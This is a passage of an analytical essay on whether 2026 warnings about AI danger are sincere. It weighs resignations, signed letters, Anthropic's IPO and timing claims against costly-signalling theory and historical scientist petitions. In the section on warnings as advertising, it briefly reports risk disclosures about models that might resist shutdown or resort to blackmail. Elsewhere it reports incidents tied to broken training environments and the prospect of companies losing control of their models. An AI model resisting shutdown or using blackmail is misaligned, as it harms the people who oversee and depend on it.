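| Signature the employer endorses | Almost nothing | Anthropic staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* |
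| Signature against the employer's line | Perhaps a manager's goodwill or a promotion | Meta staff who signed it |
| Published deadline | Trust, if the company misses it | Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research |
| Lost launch | Sales and customers | Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model, a milder case |
| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares and a career | Coxon |

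Meta's signers had less protection than Anthropic's, so each Meta signature is better evidence of what the signer believes. However, Meta's signers may not have known that Mark Zuckerberg would publish an opposing essay the same day.

A deadline is better evidence of what a company believes than a general promise, because outsiders can tell when the company has missed it. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes close to a deadline, since outsiders can count the days. But the company calls the wait experimental, so it could drop the rule without much embarrassment.

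Missing a launch costs a company money, but outsiders have trouble telling caution from an ordinary delay. A model may be late because it performs badly or because the data centre is not ready, and the company can then describe the delay as restraint at no extra cost. Competitors may be able to judge better than the public, because they know how long such work usually takes.

A lost launch can cost far more money than any resignation, but a company spreads that loss over its shareholders, while a researcher who resigns bears her own loss alone. The three best-known resignations in this field cost the people who resigned very different amounts.

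### Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon

Geoffrey Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. Daily Times described his job there as part-time. He announced his departure in May 2023, at 75. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because people could misuse AI. He consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

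Leaving a part-time job at that age after such a sale was probably no great financial sacrifice, and Hinton did not claim it was. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he denied wanting to criticise the company. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* reported that he told an interviewer he could not speak so openly while Google was paying him.

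His departure therefore works better as a way of making his later talk more credible than as a costly signal. In terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, he reduced the gap between his interests and his listeners'. Publicly regretting the work that made him famous must also have hurt, and an insincere speaker would have had little reason to do it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser of the "Right to Warn" letter, risked much more when he left OpenAI in 2024. People who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement could lose their vested shares, which they had already earned. He refused, and was prepared to lose equity that by his own account made up most of his family's wealth. After press reports about the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former employees from their agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

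That outcome does not make his refusal much weaker as evidence, because its strength depends on the loss he expected when he refused. Before the terms became public, there was little reason to be 90% sure that OpenAI would give way. Someone that sure would have had only a tenth of the expected loss of someone certain that it would not, so a person who only wanted to appear sincere might have taken the same gamble.

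Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a model. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation, wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", and said he was leaving the industry. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left without any Anthropic stock because he had worked there for four months and employees need six before their stock vests. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

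The timing of Coxon's resignation is the most persuasive evidence that he believed what he wrote. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited two months, collected his first shares and published the same post. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably with their stock vested. Without a figure for Coxon's shares, however, outsiders cannot tell whether he gave up a little money or a lot.

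He also still owns equity in OpenAI, so he could gain if talk of all-powerful AI raises the value of AI companies, as some cynics suspect. But he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it seems less likely that he was trying to promote either.

Coxon's accusations were restrained. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. Someone inventing a grievance would probably have accused the company of something worse. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he also wanted AI companies to coordinate and thought a temporary pause on improving model capabilities might be necessary.

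He has lost the shares for good, but he could reverse his decision to leave the industry, since a 27-year-old with his experience could probably find another job in AI quickly. His announcement makes that harder, because he would look foolish if he joined a rival next spring. The announcement is therefore some evidence of what he believes, and it will be stronger evidence if he stays out.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, which he believes "is trying its best". A resignation is therefore evidence of two beliefs: that the risk is grave and that staying would not help enough. This is one reason to expect only a small share of people who think the risk is grave to resign.

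### Where a costly act misleads

Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, asks how public gestures that require no sacrifice and have no practical effect could still reveal a politician's loyalties. He opens with Franklin Roosevelt's line "Judge me by the enemies I have made", which suggests that a gesture can be informative if it angers the right people. But a gesture that angers one audience may please another, and an observer who considers only the first will miss any support the speaker gained.

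Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when a second audience keeps a speaker honest. Suppose a chief executive wants legislators to think AI is dangerous and customers to think it is manageable, whichever is true. Suppose also, using invented payoffs, that honesty towards legislators gains him 3 if AI is dangerous and loses him 2 if it is manageable, while honesty towards customers loses him 2 if it is dangerous and gains him 3 if it is manageable. In private, he would tell each audience what he wants it to think. In public, where both hear the same words, honesty gains him 1 in either case, so each audience can believe him, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call *mutual discipline*.

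The speaker's audience could instead be investors who take talk of danger as a sign of a powerful product. Honesty then gains him 6 in total if AI is dangerous and loses him 4 if it is manageable, so he will call it dangerous in both cases, and listeners can't tell from his statement what he believes. Whether warnings about AI are evidence of sincerity therefore depends partly on what the audience wants to hear. Companies may also profit from appearing safe, which complicates the calculation.

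Dario Amodei published his September essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed it around the offering, or that it had damaged investors' confidence. If it did no damage, the essay is weaker evidence of what he believes, because someone who didn't believe it could have published it without losing anything either.

Parts of the essay were more awkward for him. Infobae noted that he admitted Anthropic had had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less serious, partly because it had not filtered out every broken training environment. In Infobae's view, he repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point, but did so as chief executive. When two people make the same claim, the one who risks less by making it needs other evidence to be equally convincing.

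Wealth also distorts the comparison. Losing a million dollars could ruin a researcher but barely affect a founder, who might gladly trade it for a week of favourable headlines. Spence's condition concerns what the act costs the particular person, so the share of someone's wealth is a better guide than the sum. By that measure, Kokotajlo's refusal was a stronger signal than a billionaire's much larger donation would be. Rich people can still send strong signals, but they have to give up something they cannot easily replace, such as control of a company.

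None of this shows that the belief is true. People have died for religions that contradict one another, so some of them must have been wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher would come to believe the risk is grave 65% of the time if it is, and 35% of the time if it isn't. A listener who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the risk is grave should move to 65% if he learns for certain that she believes it is. Her resignation makes him only 96% sure that she believes it, so he should move to about 64%. Her signature would move him to 53%. A larger sacrifice could not move him past 65%, because it would be stronger evidence of her conviction but not of her judgement.

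To get past that limit, he needs to know how she reached her view and whether others reached it separately. Several sincere resignations from one company add less evidence than their number suggests, because the people leaving have read the same internal reports and talked to the same colleagues. A company known for its concern about AI also attracts staff who were already worried.

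## Commercial and reputational gains from warning

A sacrifice is weaker evidence of belief if it also brings a reward, and critics of the AI companies think warning about AI may bring several. Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that he felt "a little bit weird" about frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them", and that it reminded him of a Trojan horse, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). The same day, Trump accused Dario Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

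Neither man said what the companies stood to gain. Critics have suggested different gains, some of which conflict. For instance, a company that wants customers to admire its product as dangerously powerful would not want a jury to hear that description after an accident.

### Danger as advertisement

Customers cannot easily tell how capable a new AI model is. If its developer warns that criminals could use it to break into banks, customers may reasonably guess that it also writes good software. A warning can therefore work as an advertisement, and it may be more persuasive than an ordinary one because it sounds like an admission.

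When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model was more capable than any it had made generally available and that, without safeguards, people could misuse it to cause serious damage. The historian Margaret O'Mara sees this combination as new. In The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, she said that companies going public in the dotcom boom, by contrast, could promise "big, safe growth".

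But a company that sincerely thought its model both powerful and dangerous would have published much the same text. The company's statements to investors are a better test, because investors have the most to gain from a powerful product. If warnings of danger help sell a product, we would expect Anthropic to have stressed them in its S-1, the document an American company files before offering shares to the public.

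Anthropic's IPO filing lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", along with models that might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. They have a legal reason to do so, since shareholders who lose money may sue over an undisclosed risk.

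In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot". The company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as normal as it could. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had already treated the end of civilisation as an awkward risk factor that lawyers would have to word carefully. This counts against the idea that Anthropic thought fear of extinction would sell its shares.

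Being seen as dangerous can also reduce sales. During a clash with the federal government, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch. It began restoring access on 1 July. One commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) thought Anthropic was hurting itself most by getting into such a fight.

The advertising explanation works better for some dangers than for others. Warnings about misuse may well help to sell AI, because a model that can find security holes is attractive to a company with software to protect. Warnings that AI companies could lose control of their own models, which are central to the 2026 calls for restraint, are much harder to explain as advertising, because nobody wants a model that may ignore its instructions. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Amodei has said businesses want models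 they can easily control.

### Rules that favour established companies

Regulatory capture is a more serious suspicion, because it has a long record in other industries. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and one of the most useful things a government can give established firms is control over who may compete with them. Some of his evidence came from American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, which tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over distances short enough for trucks to compete, and looser where many farmers used trucks.

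A rule can keep competitors out even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose complying with a new AI law would cost each company $100 million a year. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) put Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, and the cost would be about 0.3% of that. A newcomer with revenue of $200 million would spend half of it on compliance. Amodei's proposed law would spare small developers by covering only companies at or near the frontier. But the blog Tech Trenches objects that a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same overhead with far less money.

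The American Conservative goes further and compares Amodei's plan to the railway cartels. It argues that public rates stopped cartel members from secretly undercutting one another, and that opening AI companies' books to evaluators would similarly help to police a cartel. The comparison has some merit, because an inspector who can confirm that a rival has slowed down for safety can also confirm a slowdown meant to save money. The antitrust waiver that Amodei wants would need to be narrow, as he says it should be, and someone outside the companies would need to monitor how they used it.

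The magazine also questions whether the evaluators are independent of Anthropic. Its allegations about who pays them should be checked against accounts and contracts before anyone relies on them. Even if they are wrong, any evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

A joint slowdown could be profitable. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so the company has to keep replacing its products. If every company slowed down, each model would earn money for longer.

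But there are reasons to doubt that profit explains the proposal. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. If the frontier companies slowed down and the developers of these cheaper models did not, the gap would shrink, so a slowdown would help the frontier companies only if it also slowed those competitors. Slower training also wouldn't save Anthropic much money soon, because it has promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers regardless of how its business does.

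The American Conservative suggests that the companies want relief because they are "not exactly profitable". This explanation does not fit Anthropic well. thezvi reads the company's S-1 as showing that it is already profitable for the purposes that matter most and has $131 billion on hand. The wider industry is under more financial strain. Financial Express (2026) noted that the five biggest data-centre companies issued about $170 billion of debt in 2026 before Amodei's first essay, compared with about $35 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, but called it "premature" to conclude that financial pressure explained the warnings.

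A company's motives are easier to judge from the specific rules it asks for than from the fact that it asks for regulation. A company seeking protection would want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei's November essay opposes both. However, a draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress in October would have overridden some state rules, so the company's lobbying fits the capture explanation better than its chief executive's essay does.

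Critics often cite the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) when moral campaigners and businesses want the same rule. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers' profits did not show whether the law was a good one. The comparison is harder to apply to AI because the head of a frontier company can support a rule on moral grounds and also profit from it.

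An industry may also ask for rules to make government action more predictable. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now found his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. An executive might accept a costly law if the alternative is a government that can order a new model off the market without warning. This motive is self-interested, but it is not regulatory capture, because newcomers also benefit from predictable rules.

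### Hiring people who worry

Amodei openly credits Anthropic's safety practices with helping it recruit. In a passage of his November essay that thezvi quotes, he says that many of the thousands of candidates it has recruited joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice.

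Even a slight advantage in hiring is worth a lot to Anthropic, whose revenue over the year to September 2026 was more than $6.6 million per employee. A company that issues warnings to help it hire would probably publicise them to engineers and keep the promises that recruits care about, at least while those recruits can easily leave.

Mowshowitz doubts that the candidates' explanations are fully reliable. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit in with its culture, so they may mention safety whether or not it decided their choice. A rival could then overestimate how much safety matters to recruits. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, and a precaution can be useful even if a rival adopts it for a mistaken reason.

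Using warnings to recruit people is also risky for the company. If it disappoints staff who take the danger seriously, they can do more harm to its reputation than staff who never cared. Jacob Coxon did this kind of harm when he resigned. A purely cynical company would have to judge that the recruits were worth the later public resignations.

### Being able to say "we warned you"

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but asked them to stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic". In a post quoted in KMUW's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

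He may well be right about the exposure. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that people could sue it over harm its models cause. But this exposure better explains why a company would slow down than why it would issue warnings. A company that delays a model until it is safer reduces the chance of an accident and of a ruinous lawsuit. Liability law is supposed to encourage that caution, and a company that responds to it can also believe that the accident would be terrible.

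A public warning is a poor legal defence. It may help against shareholders who claim that the company hid a danger from them. But it could easily weaken the company's case against victims of a cyberattack, because their lawyers could show that the company had foreseen the harm and released the model anyway. Amodei also opposes shielding companies from lawsuits, which does not fit a motive of legal protection.

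A separate motive is to avoid blame in the history books. A chief executive whose product causes a disaster will look less bad if he asked for regulation beforehand. Musk's wish to say "for the record" that he favoured a pause fits this motive. Such a warning need not change anything, because the speaker looks wiser afterwards even if the government ignores it. A speaker with this motive would probably publicise the warning but put little work into making the request practicable. Musk's signature fits that description better than Amodei's second essay, which sets out five elements of a law.

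### Moral grandstanding

The last reward is admiration. In *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), the philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke define grandstanding as saying something in public moral discussion largely out of a desire to be seen as morally respectable. A professor who signs a letter mostly for this reason may still believe every word of it.

Tosi and Warmke also write that grandstanders in groups pile on, repeating what others have already said, and "ramp up", each making a stronger moral claim than the last speaker to seem more committed. If a desire for admiration drove the calls for AI restraint, the requests should have become steadily more extreme. The move from a six-month pause in 2023 to a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025 fits that pattern, but in July 2026 more than a thousand employees asked only for tools to slow AI down.

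Nearly a quarter of those employees signed anonymously, so a desire for admiration was probably not their main motive. That desire better explains why celebrities and professors signed, since they risked little in 2023 and saw their names in the newspapers.

An accusation of grandstanding is hard to prove or refute, because it depends on what the speaker would have done without an audience. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei warns people about AI to protect his market position. She thinks he feels obliged to describe what he believes is coming, because his writing concedes points and takes opposing arguments seriously. That is some evidence of careful thought, but a clever man who wanted careful readers to admire him would write the same way.

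### The argument from timing

Tech Trenches argues that all of Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came near a product launch or a financing event. Its author admits he cannot prove anyone timed them, but thinks he does not need to, because "the fear and the fundraising" keep falling "in the same week".

But very few weeks were quiet. Anthropic had twelve such events between 28 May and 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) gives dates for eight model launches, and Tech Trenches adds Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The other three events are steps towards selling shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and it filed the public version on 26 October and listed on 19 November. The table shows which of the 183 days from 1 June to 30 November fall within ten days of at least one event.

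| Events | Days covered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May, 1 June, 9 June and 30 June | 1 June to 10 July | 40 |
| 24 July | 14 July to 3 August | 21 |
| 1, 22 and 28 September, 7 and 26 October, 9 and 19 November | 22 August to 29 November | 100 |
| All twelve | | 161 |

So 88% of the days were close to an event. If Anthropic had picked three dates for warnings at random, there would have been a 68% chance that all three were close to an event. The choice of events affects the figure, but not enough to make the argument work. Leaving out the launches of two smaller models, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, lowers the count to 133 days, or 73%. Adding the $65 billion funding round reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) doesn't change the count, because the round took place in late May and the early June days are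 already included.

Anthropic's three main warnings in this period came slightly less close to events than random dates would have. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro's article on 4 June came three days after the draft filing. Amodei's first essay, on 12 September, came ten days before the launch of Opus 5.5, and his second, on 30 November, came eleven days after the listing. Two of the three fell within ten days of an event, compared with an expected 2.6 for random dates. If the limit is a week, as the complaint about "the same week" suggests, only the June article was close enough, although 130 days, or 71% of the period, were.

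This does not clear Anthropic, since three dates are too few to show much either way, and a company could plan a warning a month ahead of a share sale. Even unusually close timing would be ambiguous, because a company that has just built a more powerful model has a new reason to worry about it. Better evidence would be an internal schedule showing that Anthropic moved a warning when a launch moved, or delayed one until investors were paying attention.

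Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share offering until at least 2027 has been explained in three ways, all of which could be true. He told Fortune that he was delaying it because of safety concerns. The American Conservative suggested that growing losses may be part of the reason, and Yeni Şafak reported that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first.

### What the share price can tell

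Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model. They gained $14.57 to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. The rise alone does not show that investors liked the delay or regarded the warning as good publicity.

However, MSCI, a company that compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had explained ten days earlier. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*, cited an estimate that index funds in general might buy the equivalent of 29% of the shares sold in the offering.

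Nobody can simply subtract the effect of the MSCI purchase from the rise. Investors knew about the purchase in advance, so some had probably already bought shares to sell to the funds, which would have moved part of the rise to earlier days. Joining an index also does not guarantee a rise. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reported that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100. Tech Trenches put Anthropic's rise on the morning of the MSCI purchase at about 7%, so more than half of that day's rise came later. That would fit index funds buying near the close, but it would also fit investors buying after taking a few hours to read a long essay.

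Anthropic had already disclosed in its October S-1 that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month, so investors who read the filing could have allowed for the delay before the shares began trading. The essay gave a more exact length for the delay, but it also contained proposals for a law, and OpenAI published its own proposal the same day.

Economists usually judge such a movement by comparing it with how much the share normally moves. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days, opening at $111.50 and falling below the offer price of $83 before recovering, so there was little price history for comparison. A six-week delay is also unlikely to be worth as much as the shares gained. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the rise added roughly $260 billion, nearly eight times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

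Even if the essay did cause some of the rise, the price doesn't show why. Investors might have thought the delay would prevent an expensive accident, that the proposed law would hold back competitors, or that a company worried about its own models must have very good ones. A fall would have been slightly more informative, because it would have suggested that the warning cost Amodei and the other shareholders money.

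### When interest and belief agree

A commercial motive does not disprove a moral one, though critics often write as though it does. A restaurant owner who keeps a clean kitchen may dislike both food poisoning and bad reviews. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic warned investors its brand and business could suffer if it failed to manage AI safety risks. If Anthropic is right, a selfish manager and a conscientious one would take many of the same precautions.

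Companies that believe their warnings behave differently from those that warn only for gain only where safety and profit conflict. Anthropic said in its S-1 that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that did not adopt them. If a company believes its warnings, it should sometimes accept that loss, including when customers and journalists are not watching. It should also support rules that would hurt it more than its rivals. For example, Anthropic would give good evidence of sincerity by backing a safety rule that its own best model failed and OpenAI's passed.

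Another test of motive is whether a company's warnings change when its competitive position does. A company that is behind benefits if everyone stops while it catches up, which critics suspected was Musk's motive in 2023. Thezvi judged that Anthropic had a rough patch in the summer of 2026, and Amodei published his first essay towards the end of it. By the time of his second, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 had given Anthropic clearly the best product. The motive to seek a pause to catch up should have weakened by then, but Amodei's requests became more detailed.

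A leading company might also want a slowdown, to protect its lead. But anyone who accepts both explanations can find self-interest in any request for a slowdown, so they would need to say beforehand what a sincere chief executive would do differently. Internal messages would be the best evidence, and lawsuits sometimes reveal them. If executives publicly warned of catastrophe but privately told one another that the danger was good marketing, their messages would show the commercial motive.

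## Signing as an act of conscience

A researcher may still think she ought to sign a letter even if she expects every AI company to ignore it and gains neither customers nor admiration by signing. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived the nuclear chain reaction, was in a similar position in July 1945, when he circulated a petition against dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. He later recalled that he knew by then that nobody could dissuade the government, and that the scientists could only go "unmistakably on record". Musk also said he signed the pause letter because he wanted to be on record, but Szilard had a worked-out moral reason for wanting it.

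### Voting without hope of deciding

Elections pose the same puzzle, since one ballot almost never decides a national vote, yet millions of people cast one. The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky answered that voting is mostly self-expression. *A Note on the Empirical Adequacy of the Expressive Theory of Voting* (1987) quotes them calling voting an activity that provides "an outlet for one's moral sentiments". Most actions mix self-expression with practical aims. The economist Bryan Caplan gives the example of people who join a march for gun control partly to change the law and partly to show that they care.

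Suppose a law would cost a voter $1,000, but she would enjoy voting for it as much as she would enjoy receiving $1. If her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, voting for the law costs her a tenth of a cent on average, so she votes for it. If she alone could decide, she would vote against it. Similarly, a signer may back a six-month pause because signing expresses her worry, even though she would not impose a pause if she could. Moshe Vardi, who signed the pause letter while disagreeing with almost every line, may have done something similar.

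Brennan and Lomasky warn in *Democracy and Decision* (1993, passage reprinted by DBx (2019) in *Quotation of the Day*) that voting invites "extremes of expression, both altruistic and malicious" when it demands almost nothing of the voter. They thought secrecy might favour the malicious kind. Most signatures are public, so a letter is probably more likely to attract exaggerated virtue than malice.

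Brennan and Lomasky were explaining how people vote, not arguing that they are right to vote that way. The moral argument for signing needs a further premise, that it can be good to say what one believes even if nothing comes of it. Many people accept this in other settings, such as when they go to a friend's funeral though it can no longer help the friend. But if the value lies in the expression, the expression should be accurate, so a signer who thinks the text is mostly wrong has a weaker reason to sign than one who believes it.

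### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams attacked the view that only consequences matter in *A critique of utilitarianism* (Williams, 1973). *Against Utilitarianism*, a teaching page on Williams, retells one of his examples, in which George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the work will go on without George and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal.

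If only consequences matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would probably arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarises two of his complaints, that utilitarianism holds people responsible for too much, including what others do, and that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep his integrity. Integrity here roughly means acting from the commitments that make up one's life. George's opposition to chemical weapons is hardly a commitment if he must drop it whenever doing so would have better consequences.

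The obvious objection is that George's concern for his integrity may be self-indulgent, since his children and the more zealous chemist's victims would suffer for it. Anyone who finds this objection decisive will not be persuaded by an appeal to integrity in the case of AI either.

George's example also supports refusing a job more directly than it supports signing a letter. A professor who worries about AI and has never trained a large model can sign with integrity, because the signature fits the rest of her work. An engineer at a frontier company is more like George if he had taken the job and then signed a petition against chemical weapons. Integrity gives her a reason to sign only if she also believes in her work at the company.

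### What Szilard asked of his colleagues

People who help to produce a harm have a further reason to object, because their silence looks like consent. Szilard made this argument in the letter he sent round with his petition (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wanted scientists to sign "however small the chance" of influencing events. He wrote that many of them thought individual Germans shared the guilt for Germany's acts because they had not protested, even though protest would have been dangerous and probably useless. The scientists could protest without risking life or liberty, and hardly anyone else could protest at all, because the public did not know the bomb existed.

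The scientists had made the plutonium and designed the reactors, so they were responsible for their own work. That distinguishes their position from the similar-sounding view Williams rejected, in which people are responsible for whatever they fail to prevent.

Signing cannot undo the signer's contribution to a technology. At most, she withdraws her consent to a particular use of it. The argument from complicity is therefore strongest for someone who accepts the work but objects to what others plan to do with it. Szilard was in that position, since he had wanted the bomb as a defence against a German one. An AI researcher who thinks that training the next model is itself the danger objects to her own job, and could reduce her complicity more directly by stopping that work.

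Szilard's first version, dated 3 July, asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Fifty-nine people at the project's Chicago laboratory signed, including its leading physicists, but the chemists did not. When Szilard asked them why, they said the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. He was disturbed that no other objection to killing a city's inhabitants had occurred to them.

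He then wrote a milder version, dated 17 July, which would have allowed the use of the bomb if Japan had been told the surrender terms and refused them. It drew 70 signatures, so the concession added few names. In his memoir *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Howard Gest, a chemist who had signed at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, counted about 150 names in the archives across the different versions.

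Some colleagues would sign only if the petition went through official channels. Szilard feared that officials would file it until the war was over, and he was right. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had it delivered to the office of the Secretary of War on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, while Truman was in Europe. An assistant put it in the secret file, and Truman never saw it.

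When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Hiroshima, the Army had it classified again. An intelligence officer explained that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. Szilard wanted them to draw that conclusion, but the text stayed secret until the late 1950s, so the signers had no public record of their position for more than a decade.

Officials also read the dissent as support. Szilard's petition was sent to Groves with a poll of 150 Chicago scientists, of whom 15% wanted whatever military use would end the war soonest and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy in this matter, added the two figures together and concluded that the papers generally supported the existing plans.

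Signing had worse consequences than Szilard had led his colleagues to expect. Groves searched for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, and even asked Churchill's scientific adviser whether Szilard had given away secrets, but found nothing. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few of the signers continued in weapons work after the war. Many could not get a security clearance, and others no longer wanted one. Gene Dannen, who published Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) online, found two later lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates on which many left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. That is plausible, but many wartime jobs ended in those months anyway.

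The scientists had more success that autumn, when the War Department tried to push a bill on atomic energy through Congress after a one-day hearing. Szilard and others went to the newspapers, found an ally on the committee and forced its chairman to reopen the hearings. Signing in July may have made it easier for them to organise in October, but they could also now speak in public and had expert advice on how Congress worked.

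### Refusing the money

Forty years later, American physicists combined a protest with a promise. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, began recruiting university scientists in the spring of 1985. About three thousand inquiries followed, and officials called the academic response overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". In its text, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, they argued that anyone who took part would lend their university's name to a dubious programme.

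Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to organisers' figures in the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

APS's *Interface with the Public*, a discussion of research ethics, points out that the physicists could have refused the money in silence, and that they signed a petition to send a message to Congress and the public. Signing also bound them. No law stopped a signer from applying for a grant the next year, but he would have had to break a promise that most of his department had seen him make.

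How much a signer gave up depended on his field. A laser physicist might have lost a large grant, but a cosmologist who had never wanted SDI money lost nothing. Signers kept their posts and their other funding, so the typical sacrifice was probably smaller than in 1945. People who did not sign also faced some pressure. Ruina, in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, shared the worry about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues to stay out of it.

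The pledge did not stop SDI, which could find other researchers, many of them in government and industrial laboratories. It did more to correct the impression that scientists were eager to join. Signers at Princeton had named this as an aim in NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*, and once most of the leading physics faculty had publicly refused the money, few people could still believe that scientists overwhelmingly supported the programme. Scientists who had worked in government and industry also protested in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), and Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* reported that an APS study had challenged several of the programme's technical assumptions.

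The physicists were certain of one result whatever Congress did, though, because each withheld his own labour. Szilard's signers had already done the work when they objected to its use. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* promised nothing about their own work. To follow the physicists' example, they would have had to name a project, such as an AI system that trains its successor without supervision, and publicly refuse to work on it.

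### The signature as an alibi

Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, turned Szilard down. In *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* (Teller, 1945), he wrote that he had "no hope of clearing my conscience" and that no amount of protest would "save our souls". He said he would quit if Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, but doubted he would start protesting. On this view, people have little to protest if the work is acceptable and should quit if it is not, so signing lets them avoid that choice.

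Teller overlooked people who accept the work but object to a particular use of it. Still, his suspicion is fair, and Szilard seems to have shared it. In his later short story "My Trial as a War Criminal", the Russians prosecute him for Hiroshima and he offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor has it struck out on the grounds that Szilard should have known better than to send it through General Groves.

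Signing a statement, or publicly refusing to, also makes it harder for people to misrepresent their past views in a flattering way. *Martian Perspectives* (2012) notes that in later life Teller sometimes claimed to have opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, though he had told Szilard in 1945 that using the bomb in combat "might even be the best thing".

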